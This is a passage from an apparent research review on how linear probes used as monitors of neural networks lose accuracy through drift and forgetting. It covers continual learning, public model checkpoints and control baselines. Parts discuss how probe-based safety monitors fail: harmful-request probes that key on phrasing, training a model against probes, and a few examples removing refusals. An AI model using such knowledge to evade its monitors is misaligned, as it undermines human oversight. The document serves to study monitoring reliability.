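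The change of text didn't cause the fall, since the final figures were almost the same (0.790 and 0.151) when Dingeto repeated the fine-tuning on unseen text from the original source. Applying the head loss at every tenth step preserved much more, with an AUC of 0.849 and an accuracy of 0.891. Each run used a single seed, which matters little for a fall from 0.991 to 0.169 but more for the small advantage that remained at the end.

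Dingeto measured all of this with independently fitted probes, never with the heads, because a classifier trained together with the network can look successful without making the content readable. In another run, with 512 words, the heads reached a low loss by always predicting "absent", and a fresh probe could decode nothing.

A frozen probe's score falls in all three cases, so only refitting the probe separates these losses from the drift in the story networks. Perplexity cannot separate them, because it stayed the same during the collapse. Knowing the true facts is not enough either, since they describe the story and not what remains of it in the activation. The control was also needed on Pythia-160M, where the final AUC was 0.789 but a network without heads reaches 0.770.

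### Old output heads in continual learning

Researchers in continual learning, who train one network on a series of tasks, had already run into this ambiguity. In a common set-up, all tasks share one network but each has its own output head, a linear layer that turns the last activations into an answer. When training moves to the next task, the old head stays fixed while the network beneath it changes. The old head is therefore a frozen probe, and for years its accuracy was the standard measure of forgetting.

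Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, objected that this measure counts harmless changes as forgetting, such as reordering the features that feed into a head. They proposed fitting a new linear probe on the old task's training data before and after the later tasks, and comparing the two probes' accuracy.

In one experiment, an image classifier learned ten tasks, each with ten classes from the CIFAR-100 image collection. Accuracy on the first task started at 82.2%. After all ten tasks, it was 20.8% with the old head, where guessing would give 10%, but 64.8% with a refitted probe. Making the network four times wider raised the refitted probe's accuracy to 70.5% but the old head's to only 21.2%, so the old head alone would suggest that wider networks forget just as much.

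A two-task experiment shows where in the network the loss occurred. The old head's accuracy fell from about 85% to 64%, but the accuracy of a refitted probe on the last block of layers fell by only 5.7 percentage points. Probes on the first two blocks improved slightly. The researchers compared these results with an earlier measurement of CKA, a similarity score that equals 1 when two sets of activations match up to rotation and scaling, which had dropped to 0.22 in the last block. A representation can therefore change a great deal while a refitted probe loses little accuracy.

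Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, argued that refitted probes make forgetting look too mild. A refitted probe does fairly well even before the network has trained on a task, because other images have already taught it useful features. An old head has no such advantage, since its task's accuracy starts at chance. They therefore measured the loss as a share of what the network had gained:

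relative forgetting = (accuracy just after the task − accuracy now) / (accuracy just after the task − accuracy just before it)

The researchers trained a network on 19 tasks with five image classes each. By this measure, refitted probes lost nearly all that the network had gained from a task, about as much as the old heads did. The first few tasks seemed to be an exception, so the researchers trained a second network on the same series with one task left out. Immediately after the first network trained on that task, refitted probes on it were 12 to 23 percentage points better at the task than probes on the second network. By the end of the series, the difference was at most 2.3 points for any of the nine tasks they checked. The apparent memory of a task was therefore mostly knowledge that the network would have gained from the other tasks anyway.

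The same calculation applies to Dingeto's auxiliary heads. They had raised the AUC by about 0.215 over the control, and it then fell by 0.194, so relative forgetting was about 90%.

Despite this objection, a fresh probe is enough if a monitor only needs the property to be readable now, whichever training put it there. Testing whether a network kept what a particular stage of training taught it also requires a comparison with a network that skipped that stage. Research on unlearning, which tries to remove chosen knowledge from a trained network, faces the same problem. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tested seven unlearning methods on an image classifier. Several cut the classifier's accuracy on the unwanted class to zero, yet a fresh linear probe could still recover the class. The paper rightly included a network retrained without the class, because some of that recovery might be possible even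 in a network that had never learned it.

### Grammar rules missing from the later data

Later training can't reteach old content that it never presents. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in an experiment with an artificial grammar. Each sequence starts as a single symbol, which expands into a pair of symbols. Each of those expands into another pair, and after four rounds there are 16 tokens. The main version has 24 symbols at each level, and each symbol can expand into any of six pairs, which the researchers call synonyms. No two symbols can expand into the same pair, so each valid sequence has exactly one tree of hidden symbols above it.

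Fresh and Frozen Probes trained small transformers on the full grammar for a million steps, then deleted three of the six expansions of every symbol and fine-tuned the models only on sequences that used the rest. Fine-tuning did not explicitly penalise the deleted rules, which just stopped appearing in the data. Four runs, each with a different grammar and different starting weights, gave the same pattern.

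The networks soon stopped producing the deleted rules. At first about half of the expansions in generated sequences used them, and the share fell to almost zero at every level of the tree. Rules at the lowest level disappeared first and those at the root last. But the networks could still use deleted rules that appeared in their input. When the earlier part of a sequence contained them and the next token did not depend on producing one, predictions stayed close to the best possible. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning.

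The researchers also fitted linear probes to recover the hidden symbols. At each checkpoint, they fitted a new probe on sequences that used only kept rules, then tested it on sequences in which a deleted rule had expanded the relevant symbol. The probe is thus fresh with respect to the network, but the data used to fit it included none of the content it is tested on.

Training the probe only on kept rules guards against an error that ordinary refitting allows. If the researchers had also included labelled examples of deleted rules, the probe itself might have learned which pairs belong to which symbol, as long as the activations still distinguished the tokens. A high score would then be weak evidence about the network. Without those examples, the probe can succeed on a deleted rule only if the network represents it like its kept synonyms. Later training can't have taught the network that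 equivalence, because it didn't include the deleted rules. So Hess and colleagues' objection has much less force here.

With this design, a low score shows that the network no longer represents the deleted and kept expansions alike. It doesn't prove information loss as defined earlier, because a probe fitted on deleted rules might still recover the symbol. The researchers took the best test accuracy from any layer, which makes the probe more likely to overstate what survives than to understate it.

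The networks were also retrained on the full grammar. When retraining started after the behaviour was lost but before the representation was lost, they relearned the rules at the three higher levels faster than a new network learned them. From the latest checkpoint, they relearned only the root rules faster. This test used one seed, and relearning had already begun to slow while the probes' accuracy was close to 1. Slow relearning does not by itself show that the representation has been lost, because the networks had given the deleted rules ever lower probabilities, which takes time to undo even if the representation is intact.

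### Why the two changes have different speeds

Luo and colleagues used the learning rate, η, to find out what drives each change. Their training method, Adam, rescales its updates so that each weight moves by roughly η per step. If the updates to a weight keep the same sign, it moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If the signs are random, it moves only about η√t. Covering a distance D then takes

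D/η steps under a steady push, and (D/η)² steps under random noise.

Tripling the learning rate should make a steadily driven change three times faster and a noise-driven one nine times faster. In runs at three learning rates, the loss of behaviour scaled like a steadily driven change, while probe accuracy and the representation's similarity scaled like noise-driven ones. The researchers also removed the steady push by excluding tokens from the training loss once the network had made them very unlikely. Suppression of the deleted rules then levelled off, but the representations decayed just as before.

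In Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's theory, this kind of noise only rotates a representation, because later updates correct any damage to task performance. In the grammar experiment, nothing in the data corrects damage to the deleted rules, so noise can destroy their representation as well as move it.

The result also suggests that pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values can protect unused content. When the researchers made this pull strong enough, probe accuracy stayed close to 1 for the whole run, and the networks still stopped producing the deleted rules. Strong enough weight decay, a standard training technique that pulls all weights towards zero, made the networks lose this content sooner.

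### Facts that disappear and return

The stories and the grammar both put the relevant information in the input. Other experiments test facts that a language model has to store in its weights, and they also use invented data so that researchers know what the model was taught. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) generated biographies of fictional people, with details such as birthday, university and employer. They trained a model on 100,000 biographies, then on questions about those people, and then on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10%.

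To see whether the facts had survived, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained each checkpoint on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining data didn't contain the tested answers, so a model that had lost those facts should have scored close to zero. Accuracy was nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps of the new task and still 96% for the checkpoint at the end. They call this spurious forgetting and argue that the model kept the knowledge but lost its "task alignment", the ability to apply what it knows to the task.

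Retraining the whole model is a much more flexible test than fitting a linear probe. It can find knowledge in any form that a little training makes usable, so it doesn't show whether a linear monitor would still work. It also depends on keeping the tested facts separate. The paper's safety example is therefore weaker evidence. Training on ten examples removed a chat model's refusals of harmful requests, and training on ten refusals restored them to about 99%. The model may have recovered its old behaviour, or it may equally have learned a simple new one.

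*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can regain its recall of facts without any retraining on old material. The researchers divided the possible answers to each question into two halves. A transformer first learned facts about two groups of people, A and B, with A's answers drawn from one half and B's from the other. It then trained only on new people, whose answers came from B's half. Recall of A's facts collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined.

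They explain this with a simplified memory in which each fact has a key, the vector used to look it up. All keys share a common part of strength α. When the memory trains on new facts, the hidden state h of every old fact changes at approximately the same rate:

dh/dt ≈ −α δ̄

Here δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. The new answers all lie in B's half, so their errors push every hidden state in the same direction. This shift favours B's answers over A's but leaves the differences between A's facts almost intact. The model also normalises each hidden state to a fixed length, so as the common shift grows, the part specific to each fact shrinks. Once the memory has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with those too, and training reverses it.

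In the transformer, Palit and colleagues split the change in the output scores of A's facts into the average change and the remainder specific to each fact. Subtracting the average removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. The collapse therefore resembles the shifts described earlier, which can ruin a monitor's threshold without affecting its ranking. A fixed readout can also fail at one checkpoint and partly work again at a later one, so a single low score doesn't show that the failure is permanent.

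### Stable accuracy with changing representations

Continual-learning methods can prevent most of this forgetting, but they don't necessarily stop a representation from changing. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) trained image classifiers on 20 successive tasks and recurrent networks, which process a signal step by step, on 18 tasks modelled on psychology experiments. They used ten networks for each condition. One method was replay, which mixes stored examples of old tasks into the new training data.

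With replay, the recurrent networks were at least 95% accurate in almost every test of an old task, while the correlation between their first and last activity patterns on the same trials fell to 0.59. The image classifiers could also still do their old tasks as their activations drifted, and later layers drifted faster than early ones.

Replay preserves accuracy partly because it keeps training the output layer along with the rest of the network. A frozen probe isn't updated, so it may fail even when the model's performance is steady. However, Si and Qin measured similarity and didn't fit probes. As the CKA results above show, similarity can fall a lot while little decodable information is lost, and the size of the fall doesn't indicate how much an old probe would decline.

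Developers could try to protect old probes by preventing drift, but this can make the network worse at learning new tasks. A method that strongly penalised changes to important weights nearly froze the image classifiers' representations, and these networks learned later tasks poorly. Si and Qin then added to replay a penalty for changing the first task's representation. Stronger penalties reduced drift without hurting performance on the first task, but they reduced accuracy on new tasks. A different penalty might interfere less with learning them, and the experiment doesn't show that drift itself helps learning.

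### From invented data to natural text

These experiments have exact ground truth because their data is artificially simple. Most of the networks are also tiny by current standards; the grammar models have 12.6 million weights. The effects may differ in size or kind when facts overlap and a model has learned from ordinary text.

Luo and colleagues repeated their experiment with a 34-million-weight model trained on documents that mixed English and French sentences. After fine-tuning on English alone, the model stopped producing French well before step 100. Its representation of French began to degrade only after about step 100, and from then on the model also relearned French more slowly. The order of events matches the grammar experiment, but the evidence is less direct because there were no exact hidden symbols to probe. The researchers instead compared activations for normal sentences with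 activations for the same sentences with their words shuffled. They also ran only one fine-tuning seed for each language. They found a similar separation between output and representation in two larger models for writing code, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, but only in limited cases.

Palit and colleagues tested OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, on real facts it already knew. When they taught it random facts about invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered, as in the synthetic experiments. When they taught it which companies make certain real products, recall of the old facts never recovered through training alone. Removing one direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect, so most of the old facts were still stored.

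The researchers think this happens because a product hints at its maker, as a car model suggests a carmaker, so the common shift keeps helping the model with the new facts and training does not reverse it. They tested only one model, and the two sets of facts also differed in other ways. But if they are right, recovery depends on an artificial feature of the invented biographies, which is that a person's name gives no clue to their employer.

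## Observations of public checkpoints during training

Some developers of open language models publish the checkpoints they saved during training. Researchers can use these to study probes over real training runs of models with billions of weights, trained on natural text. But they don't have the control that invented data gives them, and they usually have only one run of each model.

### Old and new probes during training on code

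Most studies of public checkpoints fit a new probe at each checkpoint. Ravulapalli and Chadha also tested a probe from an earlier checkpoint on later ones. Each of their prompts lists K pairs of a name and a one-word task, adds distracting text, and then asks for the task paired with one of the names. The pairs change in every prompt, so the name alone doesn't identify the task. The probe reads the activation at the last token and picks one of 25 tasks. A probe that detected only which tasks were in the prompt would be right 1/K of the time.

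*Fresh and Frozen Probes* applied this test to Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Code, a series of checkpoints from a 7-billion-weight model trained by reinforcement learning on code. During this training, a probe frozen from the base model lost 15 percentage points of accuracy, and a refitted one lost 7. The frozen probe's accuracy fell at every successive checkpoint. The refitted probe's mostly fell too, with a rank correlation of −0.893 between accuracy and training step (p = 0.012).

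The old probe was therefore out of date. But these figures can't be split into drift and loss, because a refitted probe can get worse even when all the information is still there.

Elsewhere in the same paper, a refitted probe on the same series shows no detected trend, while the model's own accuracy falls from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 steps. This does not necessarily contradict the 7-point fall, because the two tests differ. The test that found no trend used K = 10 and five checkpoints. Ravulapalli and Chadha give no K for the test that found the fall, and its p-values imply more checkpoints. The frozen probe's unbroken decline has p = 0.0004, which is what seven checkpoints would give (2 of 5,040 possible orderings). With five, the smallest possible p-value is 2/120, or 0.017, and a single swap of neighbouring checkpoints raises it to 0.083. The five-checkpoint test could therefore only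 have detected an unbroken decline, so its null result is weak evidence that the information stayed constant. The raw data are not public, so outsiders can't yet check whether K also matters.

Further training can also make the same kind of information easier to read. In OLMo-2-7B, fresh-probe accuracy rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The model's own errors fell from 194 out of 400 trials to 58 out of 400.

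### Fresh probes that reach their ceiling

A fresh probe stops showing change once its score saturates, which often happens early in pretraining. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, fitted probes at 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, one for every 1,000 steps from 0 to 36,000. The probes distinguished morally loaded sentences from neutral ones, such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". Their accuracy, averaged over the 16 layers, reached about 94% by step 4,000 and then stayed at about 95%.

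The Gaussian clouds from the theory section show why such a score stops being informative. A probe with its threshold halfway between the clouds is right with probability Φ(d′/2), which is 99.87% for a separation d′ of 6 and practically 100% for 12. On a test of 100 sentences, both probes would usually make no mistakes, although one representation separates the classes twice as widely.

Reblitz-Richardson therefore measured how much noise a probe can withstand. The procedure fits a probe to clean activations, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the test activations, and finds the smallest σ at which accuracy drops below 60%. This σ is called the critical noise, and a representation is called fragile if its critical noise is low. In the Gaussian example, noise reduces the separation to d′/√(1 + σ²), so the critical noise is about 12 for a separation of 6 and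 about 24 for a separation of 12, and it keeps rising with separation long after accuracy has levelled off.

In OLMo-2 1B, the critical noise did keep changing:

| Training step | Fresh-probe accuracy | Critical noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.586 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.731 | 9.1 |
| 4,000 | 0.942 | 18.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.946 | 18.4 |
| 20,000 | 0.948 | 10.6 |
| 36,000 | 0.953 | 4.7 |

Critical noise depends partly on the size of the activations. If every activation shrinks to a quarter of its size, a quarter of the noise is enough to hide the signal, even though the classes are just as separate relative to their spread. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the activations to a standard size at every layer and checkpoint, the decline in critical noise after step 10,000 disappeared. The critical noise was then 13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000. The original decline therefore does not show that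 the moral distinction became more fragile.

The paper treats this as a problem only for comparisons between layers and still recommends the raw measure for comparing checkpoints at a fixed layer. That seems too generous to the raw measure, since the decline that disappeared was between checkpoints. The raw numbers mostly reflect a change in activation size.

A fine-tuning comparison in the same paper is better supported. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned the step-1,000 checkpoint with LoRA separately on fables and fairy tales, on bare statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and on non-moral prose by Darwin. Peak probe accuracy was 0.740 for the tales and 0.750 for the other two. With activation size controlled, the critical noise was 1.75 for the tales, 1.37 for the bare statements and 1.87 for Darwin. The model trained on bare statements therefore had the most fragile representation, although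 the 95% interval for the difference between it and the model trained on tales (0.01 to 0.91) only just excludes zero.

A harder task is another way to avoid the ceiling. Counting words is enough to sort the original moral sentences with 86% accuracy, so a probe can score well with little information from the model. Reblitz-Richardson also wrote pairs in which the moral difference depends on context, such as lying to protect a brother or to humiliate him. Probes on these pairs didn't reach 70% accuracy until about step 5,000, and they levelled off at about 77%. Ravulapalli and Chadha's pairing task left even more room for change, and in one analysis of Pythia-1.4B, probe accuracy rose from 0.261 to 0.972 over pretraining.

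### Neurons that change while the information stays readable

Probes combine many numbers, so they can stay accurate while the individual neurons behind those numbers change roles. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) tracked these changes in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming, at 35 checkpoints between 4 billion and 2 trillion tokens of pretraining. The model has 147,456 neurons, defined here as the hidden units in the part of each layer that processes every token separately.

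Wilam studied 169 constructs of the Python language, such as the `for` loop. For each one, a program generated prompts in which the word plays its grammatical role and others in which it appears elsewhere, for example inside a comment. The 5% of neurons whose responses differ most between the two kinds of prompt are the construct's carriers. Even at a single checkpoint, two independently generated sets of prompts give different results for 16% of the carriers, so only turnover above that level counts as change in the model.

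By this measure, the carriers never settled for any of the 169 constructs. Near the end of training, 30% of a typical set still changed over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, on top of the 16%. Wilam had predicted that the carriers would settle. The rule for detecting settling had to be corrected after the data came in, but simulations suggest the corrected rule would have caught 99% of abrupt settlings. It would have missed gradual ones at 1 trillion tokens or later.

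Meanwhile, the constructs stayed readable. The companion paper *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) fitted fresh linear probes to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Their median accuracy was 0.653 in an untrained network, 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint and 0.999 at two later ones. These probes were at their ceiling too, so their accuracy shows that the information was never lost, but not that its encoding was equally strong throughout. The probes' margin, the average distance of test prompts from the decision boundary, rose from 13.8 to 16.5 and then fell to 14.8.

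This resembles the mouse recordings, where new decoders kept working as the neurons changed, but Wilam didn't test old probes on later checkpoints, so the other half of that comparison is missing. The old probes might still have worked. Most of them read the residual stream, to which each neuron adds a fixed vector multiplied by its activation. If one neuron takes over from another that adds a similar vector, the information is carried by different neurons, but the output of a probe on the residual stream may hardly change.

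Wilam also tested whether the model depends on its carriers, by setting them to zero and measuring how much its prediction loss rose where the grammar constrains the next token. In the 16 constructs where this was possible, removing the current carriers raised the loss more than removing random sets of the same size. The median difference was 0.06 nats (the natural-log unit of loss) at 4 billion tokens (p = 0.038), 0.25 at 84 billion (p = 0.002) and 0.40 at the end of training (p = 0.002).

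The carriers identified at 84 billion tokens gave a less clear result. By the end of training, only 14% were still in the current set. Removing the old set then hurt performance by 0.14 nats more than removing a random set, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.42. The difference was positive for 10 of the 14 constructs tested (p = 0.09), so the experiment couldn't distinguish the old carriers from random neurons.

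Wilam's conclusion that the old carriers' function "is not retained" goes further than the data. For 4 of the 14 constructs, removing the old set did more damage than removing any of 320 random sets, and four such cases would almost never occur by chance. Some old carriers probably still mattered, though not necessarily for the same construct, because carriers tend to be neurons that serve many constructs at once and the random sets don't match them in this.

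The study also tests a prediction from the theory of drift that representations of frequent inputs should change more slowly. At 19 closely spaced checkpoints, Wilam found no relation between how common a construct is and how well it keeps its carriers (median rank correlation −0.07). If this result is typical, there is little reason to expect probes for common inputs to last longer than those for rare ones.

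### Angles between successive probes

Researchers can also compare the directions of probes fitted at different checkpoints, which can show that the directions have moved even when every probe scores the same. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) did this in *Subspace Chronicles* for BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. They used five training runs of 2 million steps, each from different starting weights, and fitted probes for nine tasks, such as identifying parts of speech or the topic of a text. A probe for several classes has one direction per class, so they measured the angles between the subspaces these directions span at different checkpoints.

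Between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, when most tasks improved fastest, the subspaces rotated by about 45° from one checkpoint to the next. By the end of training, the angle was 5–20°. The late checkpoints were also much further apart, with an average gap of about 70,000 steps, so the movement per step fell much more than the angle did. Part-of-speech probes had reached more than 90% of their final score by step 10,000, but their subspace kept moving for the rest of the run.

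Probes from different runs were more than 80° apart at the same step, even though they performed about equally well. This fits Dingeto's finding that probes don't transfer between networks with different random seeds. Within a run, some of the 5–20° difference may come from the fitting, since two probes fitted to different samples from one checkpoint would also differ a little. The angle alone also doesn't determine how an old probe would score, as we saw with the stretched clouds.

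A probe's direction can change much more in some later stages of training than in others. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares probe directions across the published stages of Olmo models. The three post-trained versions had almost the same direction, with cosines of at least 0.998 (less than 4° apart). The base model's direction differed more from theirs, with a cosine of 0.72 (about 44°) at 7 billion weights and 0.83 (about 34°) at 32 billion.

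Such a rotation may be unrelated to the property the probe measures. Tsatsos also built control directions from arbitrary labels. In all four model families, the direction for prompt length rotated more during distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) than the direction for safety did.

### Where old probes keep working

How well an old probe keeps working after a model changes seems to depend on where in the prompt it is applied. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) trained probes to tell whether a person or an AI had written a German text, and moved them between the base and post-trained versions of six model families. At the tokens of the text, moved probes lost at most 0.15 of separation d′ on average, compared with probes fitted to the model being tested. At the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, they lost 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the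 layers.

Another ceiling effect explains part of the good result. For summaries of textbook chapters, 89% of the measurements at the text tokens were already at their maximum, so a small loss could not show. Short chat messages were harder and gave a fairer test, but the largest loss on them was still only 0.16.

At the last token, some information also became harder to recover with new probes. In four of the six families, probes refitted after post-training did worse than probes fitted to the base model for at least one kind of text. In Gemma 3 4B, the separation for textbook summaries fell by 0.90. This complicates monitoring because probes are usually placed at the last token, which is also where post-training changed these models' representations most.

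Some probes keep working through much of pretraining. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) describes probes that predict how well a checkpoint will do on benchmarks. Probes fitted early in the training of Apertus-8B had AUCs of 0.716 to 0.768 on later checkpoints, and one fitted at step 400,000 still scored 0.74 at step 2,627,000. Such probes may transfer more easily than most because they can rely partly on how hard a question is, which doesn't change during training. The probe's design also mattered, as one that used LoRA fell from 0.67 to 0.56 when moved to a later checkpoint.

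### Why released checkpoints rarely reveal causes

Published checkpoints show what happened in a real run, but several things usually changed at once. For instance, near the end of OpenCoder's training, the developers continued a separate branch with a falling learning rate and a different mix of training data. Carrier turnover slowed for all 169 constructs, as the theory of drift predicts when the learning rate falls, but either change could be responsible.

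In OLMo-2-7B, supervised fine-tuning always comes before the later stages, so the small changes during those stages don't show how the same training would have affected the base model. The jump in probe accuracy after fine-tuning also doesn't prove that fine-tuning created the representation, because it may have made an existing one easier for a linear probe to read.

Separating such causes requires new training runs that differ in only one respect. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) combined such runs with observations of public checkpoints. At step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's pretraining, fresh probes distinguished singular from plural subjects almost perfectly, but the model chose between verbs such as "is" and "are" no better than chance. They suspected that the output layer, which turns the last activation into a prediction, was learning too slowly to use the information.

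Fresh and Frozen Probes then reports an experiment on small models, with 31 million weights, that differed only in the learning rate of the output layer. This time the probes and outputs were compared on how common the next token would be. A lower rate produced a larger early gap between the two. The gap closed by step 1,024 at the normal rate and at four times that rate, and by step 2,048 at a quarter of it. Only one model was trained at each setting, but the result ties the delay to the output layer's learning rate, which the Pythia checkpoints alone could not do.

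## Control experiments on what a refitted probe can falsely report

Fitting a probe is itself a kind of learning, so a fresh probe can score well without using anything the network has computed. It can also score the same at two checkpoints while detecting different things at each. Most of the studies described so far still treat a fresh probe's score as an accurate measure of what a network contains.

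### Probes that learn the task themselves

Suppose a network's activations only identify the word it is processing. A probe trained on enough labels could memorise that "dog" is usually a noun and "eat" usually a verb. It would then tag parts of speech quite well, even though the network has no representation of nouns or verbs.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. A control task has the same inputs and the same set of labels as the real task, but each word gets a random label. For instance, "dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. No network could have learned these labels from text, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

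selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang fitted probes for 45 part-of-speech tags to ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe was 0.1 points better than the linear one on real tags, but 21.6 points better at memorising random ones. The larger probe's high accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Linear probes are safer, but they memorise too, scoring 71.2% on random tags.

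An untrained network provides another baseline. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word vectors through layers with random weights, and a linear probe on the result was still 96.3% accurate. So if later training destroyed everything ELMo's trained layers had learned about grammar, a fresh probe's accuracy might fall by less than one percentage point. Dingeto's control network without auxiliary heads served the same purpose.

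Accuracy leaves out how hard the probe had to work. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort in bits. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels and she wants to send them to Bob. She sends a small first batch without compression. Both then fit the same probe to that batch, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They refit the probe to everything sent so far and continue. With K possible labels and batches ending at t₁, t₂ and so on, the total length is

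t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in the next batch)

where pᵢ is the probability given by the probe fitted to the first tᵢ labels. A label costs 1 bit if the probe gave it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.15 bits at 0.9. The total is therefore small only if the probe becomes accurate after seeing few labels.

On ELMo's word vectors, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the code length needed to send the tags was 302 kilobits for the random ones and 173 for the real ones. In another test, a trained layer gave 97.8% accuracy and a code length of 192 kilobits, while a random layer gave 95.7% and 294 kilobits. Code length can show a large difference even when accuracy is near its ceiling, which would make it useful for comparing checkpoints.

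*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions an assumption behind control tasks, that the representation cannot help a probe learn random labels. A probe can only memorise a label for each word if the activations identify the word, so the control score depends on the network as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang suggest this is why ELMo's second layer had lower accuracy than the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Selectivity could likewise rise between two checkpoints only because words became harder to identify, so it is better to report both the task and control scores than just their difference.

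The objection has less force for a harmful-request probe, because each prompt appears only once. Memorising training prompts can't help on held-out ones unless the two sets share some other cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a case where position could be such a cue. Its probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. Copying works more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore fitted control probes to labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

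### Probes that read surface words

A linear probe can also pass a memorisation test and still rely on the wording of a prompt. Every checkpoint receives the same words, so such a probe's score could stay the same however much training changes the network's interpretation of them.

The usual check is a text-only baseline, a simple classifier that counts words or short phrases and uses no neural network. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025; published in Findings of ACL 2026) made this comparison for harmful-request probes. The probes read the last token at the last layer and were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the collections used for training. Naive Bayes, which treats each word or phrase as independent evidence, scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%.

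Similar scores show that the probe could have used words, but not that it did. To test this, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 99.5% accurate on the original requests from one collection but only 20.6% accurate on the cleaned ones, flagging about 79% of them as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the cleaned requests, accuracy rose to 96.0%. The content was harmless both times, so the probe must have responded largely to the phrasing.

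The probes also failed on new collections. One on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was 99.4% accurate on the type of data it was trained on, but flagged only 0.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. It flagged 5.4% of harmless instructions from another collection. Because it flagged harmless prompts more often than harmful ones, a shift in scores that ruined the threshold but preserved the ranking can't fully explain the failure. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in detectors of false statements by language models, which all performed close to randomly on new types of data.

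In another test, Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether requests were harmful, and the models were at least 96.5% accurate on every collection tested. So the models could recognise harm, but the probes had found something else that separated the training data. Wang and colleagues' claim that this problem is "inherent to the probing paradigm" is too strong, because their harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections and the probes could easily separate them by style. Pairs like Wu and Wei's, in which the harmless request differs from the harmful one by only a few words, remove much of that difference in style.

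A text-only baseline can also be a good detector. In the nine tasks of *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, probes and word-frequency classifiers often did better on new types of data than language models asked to judge the text. The baseline shows how much of a probe's score the text alone can explain, so only the margin above it is evidence about the activations.

Sometimes a probe's accuracy should be compared with that of guessing among the answers visible in the prompt. Ravulapalli and Chadha fitted probes to read the final value of a variable after a program had run. On four code models, the probes did 2.8 to 3.7 times as well as guessing from the whole vocabulary, but only 0.9 to 1.2 times as well as guessing among the values in the prompt. In a similar test about objects moved between boxes, probes read the initial description with 54% to 87% accuracy and the current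 state with at most 29%.

### Small samples and the choice of layer

A fresh probe can also look good by chance. If a probe has no real ability, the standard error of its AUC is

SE = √((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₀))

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative test examples. With 100 of each, this is √(201 / 120,000), or about 0.041.

A 2026 forum post describes training Qwen3.6-27B, a language model, to prefer answers that scored low on two probes, one for hallucination and one for weak reasoning. After 200 steps, the old probes' scores had hardly changed, but the AUC of fresh probes had risen from 0.472 to 0.528 over 11 checkpoints. The author concluded that the model had learned something the old probes couldn't detect.

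With 100 test examples per class, both figures would be within 0.7 standard errors of chance, so neither would show that the probe could read anything. The rise of 0.056 is about one standard error (0.058) of the difference between two independent scores. These scores aren't independent, because the checkpoints share their test examples, so the true uncertainty of the difference is probably smaller.

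The AUC rose at every checkpoint, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar activations, so their errors tend to move together, and slow changes in noise can produce a steady rise. The author also reports that the rise was 2.6 times as steep in the second half of training, but the published figures show a much smaller difference, with the AUC rising by 0.026 in the first 100 steps and by 0.030 in the last 100.

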